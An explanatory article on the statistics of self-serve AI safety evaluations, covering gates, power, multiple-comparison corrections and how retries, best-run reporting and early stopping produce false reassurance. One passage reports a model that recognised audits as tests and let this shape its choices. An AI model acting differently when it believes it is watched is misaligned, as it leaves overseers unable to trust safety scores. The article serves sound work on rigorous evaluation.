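# On-demand AI safety evaluations: how they mislead and how to guard against it

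## What an on-demand safety evaluation measures, and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does harm or helps someone else do it. Testers give the model a set of inputs, score its responses and summarize the scores in one or two numbers. In Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures what a model is inclined to do with a given input and how severe the resulting harm would be, rather than what the model is able to do. Other writers use the term more loosely to include tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before it releases a model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical evidence.

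An on-demand evaluation platform is software that lets any team in an organisation run such a test itself at any time, often with a single command. A team that changes a chatbot can have a safety score within hours, and that score may affect important decisions. Anthropic uses its own evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should address. The company also explains that "safer than its predecessor" means, in practice, that the new model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

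### One run, from request to dashboard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team at a company has retrained the model behind its chatbot to make it friendlier. The team wants to know whether the new version has also become more willing to help with harmful requests. It opens the platform and picks a ready-made test of 500 such requests, for instance for a phishing email or a way to track an ex-partner's phone. The result will be the share of the 500 that the model answers harmfully.

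The team first has to specify the exact model version. Providers sometimes change how a model behaves without changing its name, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, so a careful record also includes the date. The team then has to specify the prompts, which are the 500 requests and the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation. The standing instructions matter because the same model can score quite differently when told to be cautious than when told to be as helpful as possible.

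A scaffold, the software around the model, sends it the requests. For a chatbot, this may be little more than a loop that sends each request and saves the reply. For an agent, meaning a model that takes actions over many steps, the scaffold also supplies tools, handles the intermediate steps and may allow second attempts. As Anthropic notes, evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. The team must also choose sampling settings. A language model picks each fragment of text at random from a range of candidates, and these settings control how strongly it favors the more likely ones. Because of this randomness, the same request can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next.

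The next step is to score the 500 replies. Whatever scores them is called the judge. It is usually another language model following written grading instructions, though a simple rule such as a keyword search is sometimes enough. The choice of judge is easy to overlook. For example, one of the ready-made graders in *Inspect*, a widely used evaluation toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, has the model under test grade its own answers unless the user names a different model.

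Some replies will be unusable, perhaps because the connection dropped or the judge returned gibberish. An exclusion rule determines whether the platform discards them, tries again or counts them as refusals. The metric here is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of usable answers. If all 500 replies are usable and the judge marks 30 as harmful, the metric is 6%.

The configuration is all of these settings together, from the model version to the exclusion rules. A run is one execution of the evaluation under one configuration.

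The team can learn very little from the 6% alone, so the dashboard shows it beside a baseline, an earlier or reference result. Here the baseline is the old version of the chatbot, which gave 20 harmful answers out of 500, or 4%. There may also be a gate, a rule that lets a model proceed only if its results meet stated conditions. The new version would fail a gate that allows at most 5% harmful answers, but with the same 500 replies it would pass one that requires a result "not statistically significantly worse than the baseline".

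### Who starts runs, and for what

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. A user of Inspect combines a dataset, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model, and a "scorer" that grades it, which correspond roughly to the prompts, scaffold and judge above. A companion library holds more than 200 finished evaluations, and a user can run any of them on a chosen model with a one-line command. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists some of the users. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and other government institutions have also adopted the toolkit. METR, a research non-profit that also tests advanced models, has built a cloud platform on top of it. With METR's *Inspect Hawk*, a user lists tasks, agents and models in one file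 and the platform runs every combination, so ten tasks, three agents and four models would produce 120 results.

Most of those users are specialists, but EvalHub, an open-source platform from the business-software company Red Hat, serves ordinary companies that build products on AI. *Evaluation-driven development with EvalHub* (Red Hat, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare team that runs a chosen set of tests before each model update and blocks the update if the score for any medical specialty falls below its threshold. As Red Hat describes it, a request names a model and a "collection" of tests. The server sends each part of the collection to the testing tool it needs, combines the scores using preset weights, and records the results in an experiment log. Many teams can share one installation, with each team's data kept separate.

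Software can also start a run. Companies can add EvalHub to the pipeline that handles changes to their code, so that editing a prompt triggers an evaluation and a failed evaluation blocks the edit. The threshold for passing can be stored in the shared collection, and Red Hat says pipelines then pick up changes to it automatically. Anyone who changes the threshold there changes it for every team that relies on the collection. AI agents can also submit evaluations, through a feature still in preview.

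Red Hat argues that without a shared service, evaluation stays in one engineer's notebook and gets skipped under deadline pressure. That is plausible, but the company has a product to promote and offers no data.

No public study appears to have measured how often platforms like these lead their users to a wrong conclusion. The closest work examines related questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits published academic evaluations, looking at whether results from older models show what AI can do now. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes an audit of evaluation and safety failures, but it covers only ten cases, so its estimates are very imprecise. It also gives a reason why an error rate can't simply be calculated from published results, which is that academic papers on attacks may report selectively, and developers' safety reports may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never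 ran.

There are signs that the statistical side needs attention. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes statistics in AI evaluation as an afterthought, "if it is a thought at all". The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now ask evaluators, in proposed guidelines, to state how uncertain their numbers are and to deal with the errors of AI judges.

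### How much of the gap could be luck

The chatbot in the example gave 30 harmful answers (6%), against a baseline of 20 (4%). The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same underlying rate of harmful answers, and the gap is due to chance in which requests ended up in the test and in the random sampling of the model's answers.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. To get it, pool the two runs, which gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000, or 5%. The typical size of a chance gap between two runs of 500 (the standard error) is then

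√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0138,

or about 1.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 2 points is 1.45 times that, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15. Two equally safe models would produce a gap this big roughly one time in seven. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't, and the second gate lets the new version through. (The calculation treats the two runs as independent. Both versions received the same 500 requests, so a better analysis would compare them request by request, which usually gives a sharper answer.)

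A p-value of 0.15 means that if the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear 15% of the time. People often misread it as a 15% chance that the two versions are equally safe.

A confidence interval is usually more helpful. It is a range produced by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value a stated share of the time, typically 95%. For the gap between the two versions, it runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a new version that is slightly safer than the old one or one that gives harmful answers more than twice as often, a range that "no significant difference" describes rather poorly.

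Statistical power is the probability that the test will come out significant when a real difference of a given size exists. If the true rates are 4% and 6%, the power with 500 requests per version is about 30%. To reach 80%, a customary target, the team would need around 1,900 requests per version.

### False alarms and false reassurance

The platform can mislead this team in two ways. A false alarm is a result that indicates a harm or a worsening that isn't there. It wastes time and money, and after enough false alarms the team will presumably start to ignore the platform. False reassurance is a result that people take as a sign of safety when the harm is there. It may have no consequences until the model is in use.

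Ordinary significance testing limits false alarms. If the two versions are equally safe, a test at the 0.05 level will report a significant difference about 5% of the time, and only half of those reports will point towards harm. These rates stay roughly the same however many requests the team uses. Significance testing sets no such limit on false reassurance. If the true rates of harmful answers are 4% and 6%, the gate "not significantly worse" passes the more harmful version about 70% of the time. With only 50 requests per version, it passes that version more than 90% of the time. A weaker test therefore makes the gate easier to pass, which is a strange property for a safety check. If the chatbot then receives 100,000 such requests in a month, the missed difference means about 2,000 extra harmful answers.

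Suppose the team wants to announce that the new version is safer than the old one, and the evaluation shows a significant improvement by chance. Statistically, this is the same kind of error as a false alarm, a difference where none exists. But if the retraining did nothing for safety, or made it slightly worse, the team now has false reassurance backed by a low p-value. The 0.05 level limits the chance of this error in a single test, but it gives much less protection when the team can run the test as often as it likes.

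P-values and confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, it will do so in both runs, and the comparison between them won't reveal the problem. The scaffold can mislead in the same way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. The model succeeded on 5% of the cases. When another group gave it a better scaffold, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. Running more test cases with the first scaffold would have narrowed the confidence interval but still underestimated what the model could do.

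### A/B testing as a precedent

Internet companies ran into a version of this problem years earlier with A/B tests. An A/B test is an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares outcomes. An online shop might show half its visitors the old checkout page and half a new one, then count the purchases in each group. Since chance alone decides who sees which page, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the page. Companies built internal platforms for these tests, which let product managers and engineers with little statistical training launch experiments on their own. Many of them made predictable mistakes, such as stopping a test as soon as the results looked good. The people who ran the platforms responded by adding automated checks and rules about what counts as a result. A self-serve safety platform also lets people with little statistical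 training run experiments, so its builders can learn from that experience.

The comparison with A/B testing only partly applies, though. An A/B test randomly assigns a shop's real customers to groups, so the result applies to those customers, at least during the test period. A safety evaluation has the advantage that both versions of the chatbot can answer the same 500 requests, so it doesn't need separate groups. But someone wrote or picked those requests, so the confidence interval only describes the sort of requests that person thought of, and people who set out to misuse a chatbot will think of others. A/B tests can also have much larger samples, since a large website can put hundreds of thousands of users into one test. Finally, a shop can count purchases from its database, whereas a safety evaluation relies on a judge's opinion of what is harmful.

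Unlike the shoppers, models quite often know they are in an experiment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, the model's internal states indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an outsider can't tell whether to adjust the safety scores up or down.

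Arguably the most important difference between A/B tests and safety evaluations is what happens when a test finds no significant effect. A shop that sees no significant gain from a new checkout page will normally keep the old one, whereas a new chatbot that shows no significant increase in harm is released. A weak test, which can easily miss a real effect, therefore makes the shop less likely to change its page but makes a harmful chatbot more likely to be released. A team that copies its statistics from A/B testing without noticing this will guard mainly against false alarms rather than missed harm.

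The two also differ in cost. Vaccaro compares types of research by the cost of an extra trial and by how many defensible choices the researcher can make, the "forking paths" of a study. Experiments on human subjects leave many choices open, but each extra trial is expensive because someone has to recruit and pay the participants and get ethical approval. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are cheap and also leave many choices open, since another trial takes seconds and costs cents, and the researcher can vary the prompt, the model, the settings, the retry policy and the scoring.

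Her comparison is an argument with a diagram, without measured values, and it concerns behavioural research, so we have to infer where safety evaluations belong in it. The chatbot test's fixed list of 500 requests puts it near the benchmarks, but a free choice of scaffold, judge, sampling settings and exclusion rules moves it towards the agent experiments. The more settings a platform opens to its users, the further it moves. An A/B test needs fresh users and usually days or weeks of waiting, which discourages a product team from repeating it until they like the result, whereas the chatbot team can repeat its test within hours.

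## Many teams, many tests: how errors multiply

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 teams use the platform in the same week. Each team compares a new version of its chatbot with the old one on five metrics, such as help with phishing and stalking, which makes 60 tests in total. Each test is one-sided, meaning it can detect only a worsening, and it raises an alarm if the p-value falls below 0.05. Suppose also that none of the 12 changes affected safety, so every alarm is false.

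The expected number of false alarms is 60 × 0.05 = 3. To get the chance of at least one, write α for the false-alarm rate of a single test and m for the number of tests. One test stays silent with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m stay silent with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

For 60 tests at 5% this comes to about 95%. Even one team with its five metrics has a 23% chance.

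If the tests can detect changes in both directions, as in the earlier chatbot example, the three expected errors split evenly into 1.5 false alarms and 1.5 false improvements. The chance that at least one team sees a "significantly safer" result is then 78%. That team may well announce its improvement in good faith, because it never sees the other teams' 55 results.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. Drug regulators worry about it because a clinical trial usually measures several outcomes. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug makers from the US regulator, the FDA, shows how the errors add up. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good on any one outcome, it has a 22% chance of looking good on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

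### Three ways to correct, on the same five results

Suppose one team's five metrics give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.040 and 0.30. Without any correction, the first four count as significant.

The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here the limit is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the first result meets it. The method works no matter how the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of five things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

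Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the limit at each step. The smallest, 0.001, is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so it is significant. The next, 0.012, is just below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so it is significant too. The third, 0.021, is above 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, so the procedure stops there. Holm's method therefore declares two results significant and still keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Relaxing the limit is legitimate because, if the first finding is real, at most four of the five null hypotheses can be true, and if it is false, the family-wise error has already happened.

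In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed that the correction instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among significant results, counted as zero when no result is significant. Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, illustrates why this share matters with an experiment that produces only two winners. If one of about ten useless changes is falsely declared a winner, half of the winners are wrong.

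Their procedure also sorts the p-values. It gives the smallest a limit of 1/5 × 0.05, the next 2/5 × 0.05, and so on, then starts from the largest p-value and works down until one meets its limit. Here 0.30 exceeds its limit of 0.05, but 0.040 exactly meets its limit of 4/5 × 0.05 = 0.040. The procedure accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values (four in total).

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
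|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In this case Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the same four significant results as no correction. It would be stricter if fewer of the p-values were small. When every null hypothesis is true, any significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are equal.

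The choice between the two rates can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The original researchers had reported that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital (p = 0.0095). That finding missed Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 but was significant under Benjamini and Hochberg's new procedure.

They argue that family-wise control matters when a single error would probably spoil the conclusion, for example when choosing one treatment from several that beat the standard. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, where a second round of tests will catch false leads. Spotify's guidance for users of its experimentation platform adds that a false positive should do little harm compared with a missed effect. On a safety platform, these criteria would favor false discovery control for a weekly sweep whose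 alarms go to an investigator. A public claim that a model is safer than its predecessor needs family-wise control, which is stricter.

### Comparisons that share requests and baselines

The 95% figure assumed independent tests, but tests on a shared platform often aren't independent. Suppose one team compares five candidate versions of its chatbot with the same stored run of the old version. If the old version happened to refuse more requests than usual in that run, all five candidates will look worse than they are. The candidates also answer the same 500 requests, so an odd set of requests can skew several comparisons in the same direction.

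Correlation between tests doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, because expected numbers add up whether or not the tests are related. But it bunches the alarms together, so a platform with correlated tests will have more weeks with no false alarms, and then a week with several at once. People may mistake those simultaneous alarms for independent confirmation that something has gone wrong.

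Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the effect of correlation by simulating four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The models' underlying scores had a correlation of 0.5, and all six pairs were tested at the 5% level. At least one pair came out falsely significant in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, whereas six independent tests would have given 26.5%. Correlation lowered the error rate a little, but it was still almost four times the intended rate. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%.

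The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible relationship between the tests, so it is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated. Resampling methods estimate the relationship from the data instead. For the five candidates, the team would draw 500 requests at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep all six versions' answers to each drawn request together. It would recompute the five gaps, subtract the gaps in the real data so that each centers on zero, divide each by its standard error, and record only the largest. After several thousand rounds, the recorded values show how large the largest gap tends to be through luck alone. The team would use the value exceeded in only 5% of rounds as the limit for the real results.

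This works because each request's answers stay together. If the five comparisons tend to rise and fall together, the largest of them is less extreme than the largest of five unrelated ones, so the limit is lower. The Romano-Wolf procedure adds Holm's idea of removing each comparison that passes and computing a new limit for the rest.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the Romano-Wolf resampling method for AI evaluations with at least 30 items, based on simulations, and warns that it is unstable with fewer. The gain over Bonferroni is greatest when there are many combinations to compare. Eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs, and Bonferroni would miss almost all real differences except very large ones. The FDA guidance is more cautious about resampling methods. It accepts that they find more real effects as correlation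 increases, but notes that their assumptions are hard to verify in small studies.

### Rankings that fail correction

People who compare more than two models usually want a ranking, which implies comparing every pair. Mandujano Reyes compared six small, older open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

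One of those three was shaky too. When he switched to another reasonable statistical model of the same data, the p-value for that pair was 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033. A published ranking of that pair would have depended on a choice of method that few readers would notice.

He recommends first testing all the models together for evidence that they differ at all. A repeated-measures analysis of variance does this while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder than others for every model. On the real data, that allowance lowered the joint test's p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005. In his simulation, the test gave a false positive 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The evaluator should compare pairs, with a correction, only if the joint test is significant. For right-or-wrong scores, he advises checking the result with the Friedman test, which is based on ranks.

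*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library for such comparisons and tries it on a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the published accuracies suggests that each would have been significant at the 0.05 level if tested alone. Chandrahas had only total scores, not answers to individual questions, so he had to treat the models as if they had been tested on different questions. He therefore regards three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

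The problem is smaller when the models' scores are further apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, compares nine much newer models on about 160 tasks. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps remained significant, and the two exceptions were between models next to each other in the ranking.

None of these is a safety test, but ranking models by their rate of harmful answers involves the same number of pairs, and the gaps between successive versions of one company's model may be small. Detecting such small gaps takes more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction over 40 pairs of models requires about 2.1 times as many test items to detect the same gap. With the items available, none of the gaps of 2% or less could be resolved after correction.

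### Who decides which tests belong together

Each of these corrections needs a value for m, and on a shared platform the right value isn't obvious. If each of the 12 teams corrects for its own five metrics, it uses a limit of 0.01. Each team then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of the 12 gets one is still about 45%.

If the platform corrects for all 60 tests, the limit drops to about 0.0008. This brings the overall rate down to 5% but makes real problems much harder to detect. The earlier chatbot's true rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 6%, and each version was tested on 500 requests. A one-sided test at 0.05 detects this rise about 42% of the time (the 30% given earlier was for a two-sided test), but only about 5% of the time at the corrected limit. The team's ability to notice a problem would also depend on how many other people in the company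 ran tests that week, which is hard to defend.

The published advice mostly assumes one study with one person in charge. The FDA guidance groups the outcomes of a single trial into primary, secondary and exploratory families, and requires no correction for exploratory ones because people generally don't use them to support conclusions. Chandrahas corrects for every comparison an analyst made, including those left out of the write-up. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* specifies two families before any p-values are known, one for neighbours in the ranking and one for all pairs. None of this advice covers teams that don't know of each other.

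A sensible answer is to define the family by the decision the tests inform. A team deciding whether to release its own chatbot should count the tests that could have changed that decision, here five. A head of safety who looks through all 60 results and reports the most striking one should count 60, because any of the others might have taken its place. The same p-value of 0.003 would then be significant for the team but not for the head of safety, who had 12 times as many chances to find something striking.

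Teams also have an interest in how the family of tests is defined. A team that wants to claim an improvement benefits from a small family, and can get one by submitting its five metrics as separate requests. If the gate only requires that a result be "not significantly worse", a team benefits from a large family instead. Adding 20 irrelevant metrics to its five lowers the Bonferroni limit from 0.01 to 0.002, which makes a real worsening easier to miss. Only the people who run the platform can see all the tests, so they are better placed than the teams to define the family, and they should do so before the results come in.

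### Passing every gate, or passing one

So far we have considered the chance that any of several tests gives a false result. A release decision usually combines results by a more definite rule, and the right correction depends on that rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) worked this out for Spotify's experiments in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. They point out that the familiar corrections assume one significant result is enough for success, and are typically wrong under a different decision rule.

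Suppose a company requires a model to pass ten gates, one for each type of harm. The company considers an increase of 2 percentage points in harmful answers unacceptable, so a model passes a gate only if the data rule out an increase that large at the 5% level. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis is that the model is unacceptable, and the team has to supply the evidence against it.

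A model that is unacceptable on phishing has at most a 5% chance of passing the phishing gate. Adding nine gates for other harms can't increase its chance of release, because it still has to pass the phishing gate. Schultzberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a product must pass every non-inferiority test, there is no need to tighten the significance level of each test.

If an acceptable model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The company would therefore reject nearly nine out of ten acceptable models. If the gates' results were positively correlated, the chance of passing all ten would be higher, reaching 80% if the gates always agreed.

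The remedy is to divide the permitted chance of wrongly failing a good model among the gates. To keep that chance at 20% overall, each of the ten gates can wrongly fail a good model only 2% of the time, so each test needs a power of 98% rather than 80%. This takes about 2.2 times as many requests per gate. To avoid paying for them, a company may be tempted to loosen the significance level instead. For drugs that must work on two outcomes, the FDA guidance calls it unacceptable to loosen the level from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07.

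The protection applies to one model at a time. If 12 teams each submit a model with an unacceptable phishing problem, and each model has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass.

It also disappears if the gate requires only that the model is "not significantly worse". The null hypothesis is then that nothing has changed, so a model passes by default. Ten such gates at the 5% level would stop a harmless model about 40% of the time, so a team will probably complain about false alarms, and someone may suggest a Bonferroni correction. The correction looks more rigorous and fixes the false alarms, but it also makes the gate more likely to pass a harmful model. The chance of missing the chatbot's rise from 4% to 6% goes up from 58% to 87%.

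Spotify's rule is to release a change only if at least one of the metrics the change is supposed to improve is significantly better and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. A change also fails if any metric is significantly worse or if the experiment looks faulty. For the retrained chatbot, the friendliness metrics would be the ones to improve, and each type of harm would be a guardrail. The team would divide the significance level among the friendliness metrics only, since it gets several chances to succeed on those.

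The situation is much worse if one pass out of several is enough. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that would count as effective if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. For a safety platform, imagine a policy that lets a team submit a satisfactory result from any one of five approved tests of resistance to misuse. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one. With ten approved tests, the chance is 40%. Every test the company adds to the list, perhaps in the belief that it is being thorough, increases the risk of false reassurance. Bonferroni is the right correction here, with a limit of 0.01 for each of five tests. (Repeating one test until it passes has a similar effect.)

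### How many significant results are false

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) uses the term "false positive risk" for the probability that there is no real effect when a result is significant. The p-value doesn't give this probability, even for a single, properly corrected test, because the risk depends on how often the changes that people test have a real effect.

Let π be the share of tests in which the null hypothesis is true, α the chance of a false positive in such a test, and 1 − β the power. Then

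false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

By published estimates, about 10% of the ideas tested at Booking.com, Netflix and Google Ads were real improvements. Suppose that 1,000 such tests cover 100 changes that help and 900 that do nothing. The usual two-sided test at the 0.05 level has a 2.5% chance of wrongly calling a change that does nothing an improvement, so the 900 produce 22.5 false successes on average. With 80% power, the tests also find 80 of the 100 changes that help. That makes 22.5 of the 102.5 apparent successes false, or 22%, where many people would have guessed 5%.

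With 20% power, the tests find only 20 of the 100 real improvements but still produce the same number of false ones, so the risk rises to 53%. Kohavi and colleagues apply the formula to an A/B test publicised by a marketing website. The reported result was a 337% increase in sales conversions from a new page, with a p-value of 0.009 and about 80 visitors per version. They calculated that such a small test had only a 3% chance of detecting even a 10% improvement. Even if a third of the tested ideas were good, as Microsoft once estimated for its own, the result would have a 63% chance of being false.

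The success rates in these calculations are rough, and companies may count successes differently. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte instead analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments on a commercial testing platform. The platform was Optimizely and the experiments date from 2014, according to the newsletter of MarketerHire, which interviewed Berman. Nobody can tell which individual effects were real, so Berman and Van den Bulte used three methods to estimate the share of false ones. They estimated that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries, and 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level. They attribute this mainly to the fact that about 70% of the changes had no effect.

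Tests can also mislead when the effect is real, because a test with low statistical power reaches significance mostly when chance has exaggerated the effect. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports large-scale replications of eight well-known A/B test results. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

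There seem to be no comparable estimates for safety evaluations, so π is unknown. If, for illustration, one in ten changes to a chatbot made it more harmful and the tests had 30% power, as in the earlier example with 500 requests, about 43% of the alarms would be false. The formula also applies to claims of improved safety, where a false positive is false reassurance. Kohavi and colleagues recommend that platforms display the false positive risk beside the p-value, with π estimated from each platform's past experiments. A safety platform could do the same once it had followed up enough of its results.

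They also recommend repeating surprising experiments, and Berman and Van den Bulte favor two-stage designs. This is good advice for claims of improvement, since a false improvement is unlikely to appear twice, but alarms need more care. If a real worsening has only a 30% chance of showing up in each run, canceling every alarm that the second run doesn't confirm will discard 70% of the genuine ones.

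## Retries, early stopping and reuse of the same test

The calculations so far assumed that each model gets one attempt at each test. But when a run takes only a few hours, a team that fails a gate can try again. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and every attempt uses a fresh set of requests. Its chance of passing at least once is 23% in five attempts and 40% in ten. The arithmetic is the same as for the list of approved tests, but here the team sees each failure before deciding whether to try again. Even an honest team may retry until it passes, because people who believe their model is safe tend to see a failed run as a fluke and stop testing once a run passes.

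### The best of ten runs

Picking the best run also distorts the number that the team reports. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 10% and each run uses 500 fresh requests. The standard error of one run is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or about 1.34 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so a team that reports its best run will report about

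10 − 1.54 × 1.34 ≈ 7.9%.

With three runs, the expected best result is about 8.9%. If a gate allows at most 8%, this model would pass about 7.5% of the time on a single run, but about 54% of the time if the best of ten runs counted.

The bias comes from discarding nine of the ten runs, not from repeating the test. If the team pooled all ten, it would have 5,000 requests and a standard error of about 0.4 points, a much better estimate than any single run could give.

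The bias is smaller if the team reruns the same 500 requests and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If request i has probability pᵢ of getting a harmful answer, the variance of the harm rate between reruns is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², where n is the number of requests. A request that the model always refuses, or always answers harmfully, adds nothing to this sum. Suppose 25 of the 500 requests always get a harmful answer, 100 get one a quarter of the time, and 375 never do. The average harm rate is still 10%, but the standard error between reruns falls to 0.87 percentage points, and the expected lowest rate in ten runs is about 8.7%.

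Real models seem to handle most requests the same way each time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using 20 combinations of seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations. When only the seed varied, the figure was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes in label came from the judge rather than the model.

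Reruns can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. If the 500 requests happen to be ones the model handles well, every rerun will be skewed in the model's favor. Ten passes on the same requests are therefore much weaker evidence than ten passes on fresh ones.

Repeating a test is useful as long as all the results are counted. For one of Larsen's models, a single response at temperature 1 agreed with the verdict from many responses only 90% of the time. He recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adds that averaging over runs hides which items the runs disagreed on, and its software reports the variation for each item alongside the average. This matters for safety because users can retry too. If a request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, a user who tries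 it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### When a rerun is legitimate

A team has to rerun an evaluation if the server crashed halfway or a tool the model needed was broken. The rerun is harmless if the reason for it has nothing to do with the result. One practical check is whether someone who could see the error log but not the score would have ordered the rerun.

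Teams probably look harder for faults after a bad score than after a good one. The effect can be small if the faults are real. Suppose a fifth of all runs have a genuine fault, unrelated to the score, and the team looks for one only when the model fails, then reruns the test if it finds one. An unacceptable model's chance of eventually passing then rises from 5% to about 6%. But if the team can find something wrong with any failed run, it has unlimited retries, and the model will eventually pass.

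Some faults depend on the model's behaviour. An agent that tries to delete files may crash the test environment, and a long harmful answer may be cut off before the judge can read it. Discarding those runs and trying again would remove the evidence of harm. A safer rule is to rerun only for faults the platform's operators listed beforehand, and to keep the abandoned run on record.

### Stopping when the result looks good

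A team can also mislead itself within a single run. Suppose the platform sends the requests in five batches of 100, and after each batch the team compares the new chatbot with the old one. It stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. If the two versions are equally safe, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%, and with ten batches it would be about 19%. (Five separate tests would give 23%, but these five checks share much of their data.)

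The problem gets worse the longer the test runs. As data come in, the gap between the versions, measured in standard errors, drifts up and down by chance. If the limit stays at 1.96 standard errors, the gap will eventually cross it, so a person who could wait forever would be certain to get a false positive, as *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out. In the paper's simulations, constant checking more than doubled the error rate within 10,000 observations.

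On a safety platform, the more serious mistake is to stop testing as soon as the model passes. Under the non-inferiority gate described earlier, an unacceptable model has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the team checks the results up to five times and may stop at the first pass, that chance rises to about 13%. Adding another 500 requests after a narrow failure is a similar mistake and can raise the chance from 5% to about 8%.

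If the gate requires only that the model is "not significantly worse", a team can pass without a lucky result by stopping after the first batch, when there is too little data for almost any difference to be statistically significant.

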